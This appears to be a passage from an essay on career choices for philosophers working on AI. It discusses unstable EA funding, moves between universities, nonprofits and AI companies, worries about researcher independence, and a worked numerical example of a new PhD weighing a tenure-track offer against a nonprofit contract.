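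In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants, and to stop expanding into new ones. Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in funding research on the moral status of digital minds, but Good Ventures would not pay for it. Moskovitz said that every cause took some of his energy as well as his money, and that he found it harder to spare energy for causes he was less sure about. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that relying so heavily on one donor was a structural risk.

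In October 2025 Good Ventures, the field's largest donor, again became open to funding work on digital minds, less than two years after ruling it out. Open Philanthropy played down the change because by then it was also directing money from other donors. An American student who began a PhD on AI consciousness in 2023 would have seen both decisions before finishing the degree.

These cases concern the choice of subject. Evidence that EA donors demand particular conclusions is harder to find, and GPI's employment of a sceptic like David Thorstad counts against the idea. Academic funders also shape topics, as FHI's early grants show. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is more valuable than a large amount of money. A philosopher with an offer from an EA-funded institute should consider how long its grants last and what they are for, as well as their size.

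### Whether closures matter if new money keeps arriving

The Long-Term Future Fund had made small grants since 2017, often to individuals with early-stage projects. In 2026 its managers decided to close it because they had other work that seemed more valuable and because far more funders now support AI safety than when they began. One of them wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, had also made some of the most exciting grants difficult, because grants to individuals or for work close to politics could create legal or reputational risks for the host. Over time, the manager had begun to consider those risks when choosing grants. A host can therefore influence which topics get funded even if it doesn't employ the researchers.

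This ending was much gentler than FHI's. The managers planned to give about $2.8 million to existing applicants and longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor called the Transformative AI Fund. With the applicants' consent, they also passed applications to a new platform called Lightcone Commons, which was expected to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round, four to seven times what the old fund had left. Some of the managers also planned to keep making grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. The change is probably worst for people whose work has little to do with AI, because the old fund covered the long-term future in general and its direct successor supports only work related to advanced AI.

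Defenders of EA-funded careers can point to this as evidence that the field can outlast its individual institutions. The Centre for the Governance of AI outlasted FHI, and by 2025 several former FHI researchers had reunited at Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford. The fund's managers also expect billions of dollars in donations from employees of AI companies. With that much money available, a researcher who loses one post should find it easier to get another than FHI's staff did in 2021.

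The new donors have much of their wealth in the same few companies, so a fall in those companies' value would hurt many of them at once. Bankman-Fried's money also looked plentiful in the summer of 2022, and it was gone by the end of the year. Donors who work at AI companies may also be less willing to fund philosophers who think those companies should not exist, though it is too early to tell.

More money for the field does not guarantee a job for any particular person. Sandberg writes that FHI's junior researchers "have gone on to great things", and many clearly have. GPI lists 14 placements for its junior economics researchers, at places like Berkeley, Stanford and MIT, but gives no such list for its philosophy postdocs. APDA tracks philosophy PhDs, but nobody seems to have tracked everyone who has held an EA-funded post. Accounts from successful organisations' websites and former colleagues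 would leave out a philosopher who could not get a second contract during the freeze and then gave up research.

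## Moving between universities, nonprofits and AI companies

### Which moves are hard to reverse

Philosophers can leave academia at almost any time, but returning is much harder. 80,000 Hours warns that hiring committees care a lot about recent publications and treat a "stale" PhD, one finished some years ago, as a bad sign. Someone who spends four years after the PhD in a government job will be competing with people who spent those years writing articles.

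PhD admissions committees, however, don't generally hold a few years in another job against an applicant, and 80,000 Hours thinks this makes a very strong case for exploring other careers first. A graduate who tries an AI nonprofit for two years and dislikes it can still apply for a PhD. Students can usually leave a funded PhD programme after two years with a master's degree, but 80,000 Hours says it isn't considered appropriate to start with that plan. A separate master's is a fairer test of whether philosophy suits someone, though it can cost $15,000 to $70,000.

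The warning about stale PhDs applies to some jobs much more than others. Hiring committees want recent research, and a philosopher at a nonprofit can meet that demand by publishing in journals. By contrast, according to 80,000 Hours, part-time teaching by the course leaves very little time for research and can even hurt an applicant for tenure-track jobs. If that is a new PhD's only academic offer, a research post at a nonprofit is probably both a better job and a better way back into academia.

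The best data on people who leave academia cover AI researchers, few of whom are philosophers. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* reports that those who move permanently from academia to industry publish 65 percent fewer papers a year, while earning 63 percent more than similar people who change jobs within academia. About 70 percent of those who move are still at companies five years later, according to a Chinese article, 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), which cites what appears to be the same study of about 42,000 Americans.

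Many of the 70 percent presumably stay because they like the money and the computing power, and wouldn't go back if a university offered them a job, so the figure doesn't measure how many are stuck. The fall in publications is more worrying for philosophers, since a hiring committee would look at their publications.

Some philosophers return to academia after working in industry. Tim O'Keefe spent a year after his PhD at Cycorp, a company that tried to write down common sense in formal logic, and went on to an academic career in ancient philosophy. He described the job in a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026). Another commenter mentioned Pak-Hang Wong, who worked in industry for a while and is now back in an academic post. These two cases show only that returning is possible, and O'Keefe was away for just a year.

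### Whether AI is moving too fast to wait

80,000 Hours advises waiting for tenure before a risky change of topic, but this can mean a long delay. By its timetable, someone who finishes a PhD in 2027 would get tenure between 2034 and 2039.

Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder, summed up the opposing view in 2014 when he wrote that we now have "philosophy with a deadline". Semafor's *AI revolution boosts work for philosophers* repeated the phrase to explain why AI companies want philosophers. Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a discovery's value lies in having it earlier than we otherwise would. If machines far more capable than us will soon be able to do philosophy, most traditional questions can wait for them. The urgent questions are those we need to answer before such machines exist, because the answers affect how we build them.

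Bostrom's argument is a good reason to hurry, but only on questions that seem to have a deadline, such as how a company should train a model to be honest. It doesn't give a philosopher a reason to leave a secure job to write about AI and whether numbers exist, since that question has no deadline. The argument also depends on how soon the machines will arrive. If they are 40 years away, a philosopher has time to get tenure first and still spend decades on the urgent questions.

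AI is moving quickly. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, by the legal scholar Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026), cites OpenAI's estimate that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour at the company. Staff at such companies also use models months ahead of those available to the public. A philosopher who waits until 2034 may find the systems they meant to study long obsolete.

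Hurrying also carries a risk, because bad philosophy of AI is of little use however urgent the question. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* quotes Lila Shroff of The Atlantic, who finds the "careful thought" of philosophy at odds with the "frenetic pace of AI". The article also reports a worry among experts about a rush of low-quality work.

Few people have to choose between leaving philosophy to work on AI and ignoring AI until they have tenure. So many philosophy job adverts now mention AI that a new PhD can work on it openly and still hope for a university post. People do face that choice if they work on questions that no journal wants to publish on, or that an AI company needs answered within months.

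### Where people from the Oxford institutes went

Some researchers have moved from EA-funded posts at FHI and GPI to faculty jobs. Rebecca Roache, one of FHI's early researchers, later got a permanent philosophy post at Royal Holloway, University of London. David Thorstad, a sceptic about runaway AI, left GPI before it closed and took a tenure-track post at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. That job becomes permanent only if he gets tenure. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist, went from GPI to an assistant professorship at Cambridge.

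Robert Long, who agreed to study digital minds to get his job at FHI, then moved to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He now runs Eleos AI, another nonprofit, which studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing or moral status. Patrick Butlin moved from GPI to Eleos. Adam Bales, also from GPI, works at Google DeepMind.

A new PhD can't use these six examples to estimate how likely each outcome is, because they are the people whose names are easy to find, and they don't show how many others applied for the same jobs and failed. They also don't show that the institutes made the difference. Long had a PhD from NYU and Thorstad one from Harvard, so they might both have done as well after an ordinary postdoc. Long also had good timing, since demand for work on digital minds grew while he was doing it. Roache entered a very different job market, in which an interest in AI was more likely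 to seem eccentric than to help. But the examples do show that taking EA money doesn't rule out a university career. Thorstad's is the strongest evidence, because he published in ordinary philosophy journals throughout and criticised ideas that many of GPI's donors held.

### Keeping a university post while working elsewhere

The safest way to try another job is to take leave from a permanent one. Eva Vivalt, who ran GPI on leave from Toronto, planned to go back each autumn, or at least the first one, to do the teaching she owed. She listed among her GPI colleagues Julian Jamison, on leave from Exeter, and Mattie Toma, visiting from Warwick Business School. All three are economists, but the arrangement isn't specific to economics.

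AI companies recruit in the same way. In the Washington Post article *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Tiku (2026) names four professors who had gone to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, all on leave from their universities. Minutes after winning the top prize in mathematics, one of them, Jacob Tsimerman, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division.

Leave lets a professor try working at an AI company without giving up a university post, but the university may still lose the professor. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that he expects most of his colleagues who are on leave at AI companies to stay there, according to 张's summary of the report in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to graduate students with very little equipment. Philosophers may be less tempted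 to stay because they need less equipment, but some still do. Ben Levinstein, an associate professor at the University of Illinois, went to Anthropic on leave and then decided to give up the Illinois post, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*.

Part-time posts also let philosophers work at a university and an AI company at the same time. Henry Shevlin has kept a part-time role at Cambridge alongside his job at Google DeepMind. David Kinney was a visiting researcher at Google from October 2023 to December 2024 while employed first at Yale and then at Washington University in St. Louis. Harvey Lederman, who has been on leave from the University of Texas, is joining Anthropic to work on alignment and the character of its models, and says he will keep teaching at NYU.

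It is unclear whether such arrangements are becoming rarer. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) found professors who had seen no change, but NYU's Bari thought that competition for talent had made companies less willing to share people. Both could be right if companies insist that engineers work full-time but care less whether a philosopher spends two days a week elsewhere.

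People without a permanent post can't take leave from one, so for most new PhDs the practical way to keep the option of returning to academia is to publish in journals. Not all nonprofits allow time for this, because a report for policymakers can appear in weeks while a journal article may take years. But while at Eleos, Long published an article in *Philosophical Studies* with Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims on whether protecting people from AI conflicts with protecting AI systems from people. Anyone considering a nonprofit's offer should ask how many of its philosophers published in journals last year, which is better evidence than a promise of "academic freedom". Small consulting jobs carry even less risk. Samuel Elgin gives AI models moral dilemmas, presses them on the weak points of their arguments and writes up the results for the companies as light work on the side.

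### AI companies as a third option

Few philosophers work at AI companies. In March 2026, Daily Nous named four at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind, and thought DeepMind probably had others. Lederman and Shevlin bring the total to 11. The programmes in the latest survey of philosophy PhDs produced about 570 graduates a year, so 11 jobs would employ about 2 percent of one year's graduates. Several of the jobs went to people who already had an academic reputation.

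Other philosophers work for AI companies in less obvious roles. Heather Whitney, who completed all of an NYU philosophy PhD except the dissertation, is a lawyer at Anthropic. Lisa Miracchi Titus left a tenured post at the University of Pennsylvania and now works on AI policy at Meta. Jobs like these make the market larger than 11, but they often require a second skill. One commenter on the Daily Nous list, who was about to finish a PhD in AI ethics and governance, wrote that most company positions they came across required hands-on programming experience.

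The press has made the market sound much bigger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked of "hundreds of moral philosophers" in connection with ChatGPT's rules, but he can hardly have meant hundreds of staff. Aaron Kagan, who has a philosophy PhD and has worked at Google and Meta, argues in *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake* that the new career path for philosophers is less clear than the articles make it look. One reader of Daily Nous' *NYT* (2026) pointed out that a New York Times feature on the subject began as if it were about people with undergraduate degrees in philosophy, then discussed only people with PhDs.

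The philosopher Luciano Floridi told The Economist that departments were "haemorrhaging" staff to AI. In Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers*, Brian Leiter calls this "obviously nonsense", since there are still far more philosophy PhDs than jobs and only a handful of people are leaving. He also wishes somebody would publish actual figures.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, comes closest to replying. In the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026), he says of philosophers that the company has "just hired a whole bunch of them". Even if that means 20 people, Leiter is right about the profession as a whole. The odds could still be good for a philosopher who already specialises in AI, because few people have that expertise, but they are hard to judge because nobody has published the number of applicants for these jobs.

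Independence is a more serious concern than numbers. Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the tech industry would not let them publish. He wouldn't name the companies, so nobody can check the story, but he has no obvious motive to invent it. He chairs a political fund that Anthropic backs. Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks independence suffers even before anyone is hired, because researchers who might want a job at Anthropic one day are careful about what they study and recommend.

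The companies reply that they publish a lot, including unflattering findings. Clark has said that Anthropic's research produces better data for the world even when the findings about AI are negative. In University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude’s constitution* (2026), the Dundee philosopher Oisín Keohane accepts that anyone who sells philosophy as a guarantee of ethical AI is overselling it, but notes that Anthropic refused to let the American government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That refusal is decent evidence that a company will sometimes stick to a principle when doing so hurts it, but weaker evidence that one of its philosophers could publish an article arguing that the company should shut down.

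How much this matters depends on what the philosopher wants to do. Someone who wants to shape how a model behaves can do it much more directly inside the company, and may not mind if the best work stays private. But a philosopher who wants to advise governments on whether to trust AI companies should probably not be on their payroll. Frazier and Chandar stayed in academia partly because they fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

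Nonprofits don't avoid the problem entirely, since a growing share of their money comes from people who work at AI companies. Casper has vowed never to work for a big technology company, but he would accept AI companies' money through a third party. He doubts that anyone can do AI research without being involved in something questionable.

### A new PhD with two offers

Suppose Priya finishes her PhD in summer 2027 with two offers: a tenure-track university post with a moderate teaching load and a two-year research contract at a nonprofit. She wants to do as much useful research on AI as she can. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

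In a year at the nonprofit she does one year of useful research, compared with 0.4 at the university, where teaching and administration take up much of the rest of her time. By September 2029 she will have done 2 years of research at the nonprofit or 0.8 at the university.

If she expects the important decisions about AI to be over by September 2029, only the work she does before then counts, so the nonprofit is clearly the better choice. She could leave the university for a nonprofit in 2029, but she would not make up the 1.2 years of research she had missed.

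If she expects advanced AI to be a long way off, her work might count for 20 years. Staying at the university and getting tenure gives her 20 × 0.4, or 8 years of research. The nonprofit gives her 2 years of research, plus whatever she manages in the other 18. Say she has a 50 percent chance of getting another academic post like the one she turned down, and otherwise stops doing research. Her expected total is then 2 + 0.5 × 18 × 0.4, or 5.6 years.

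She might also be able to take both jobs without giving up much. Departments sometimes let a new hire start a year late, and the nonprofit might accept her for one year instead of two.

| | University now | Nonprofit for two years | Nonprofit for one year, then university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in September 2029 | Two years into probation | Contract over | One year into probation |
| What she can't get back | 1.2 years of early research | The tenure-track offer | 0.6 years of early research |
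| Research that counts, short expectations | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Research that counts, long expectations | 8.0 | 5.6 | 8.6 |

Starting late is better than starting immediately under both views of AI, so Priya should ask to start late before doing anything else. A one-in-five chance of failing to get tenure would lower all the long-run totals but not change their order.

If the department refuses, she has to decide how likely each view is. On these numbers, the nonprofit is the better choice only if she thinks short expectations are at least twice as likely to be right as long ones. If she also thinks a year's research matters three times as much when the decisions are coming soon, a 40 percent chance that short expectations are right is enough.

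The result depends most on what happens after the contract ends. To match the university's 8 years on the long view, Priya would need to average a third of a year of research a year over the 18 years after 2029. If only academic posts were open to her, she would need an 83 percent chance of getting another one, which is far too optimistic in a market with well over 100 applicants per job. But if nonprofits and AI companies keep hiring, six years in full-time research jobs would be enough. A philosopher who expects AI to take decades may therefore still reasonably choose the nonprofit, provided they also expect the funding to last.

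The university job would also make it less risky for Priya to change course. If AI moves faster than she expected, she can apply to nonprofits in 2029 while still drawing a salary. If she takes the nonprofit job and AI moves more slowly than she expected, she will be looking for an academic post with her contract about to run out.
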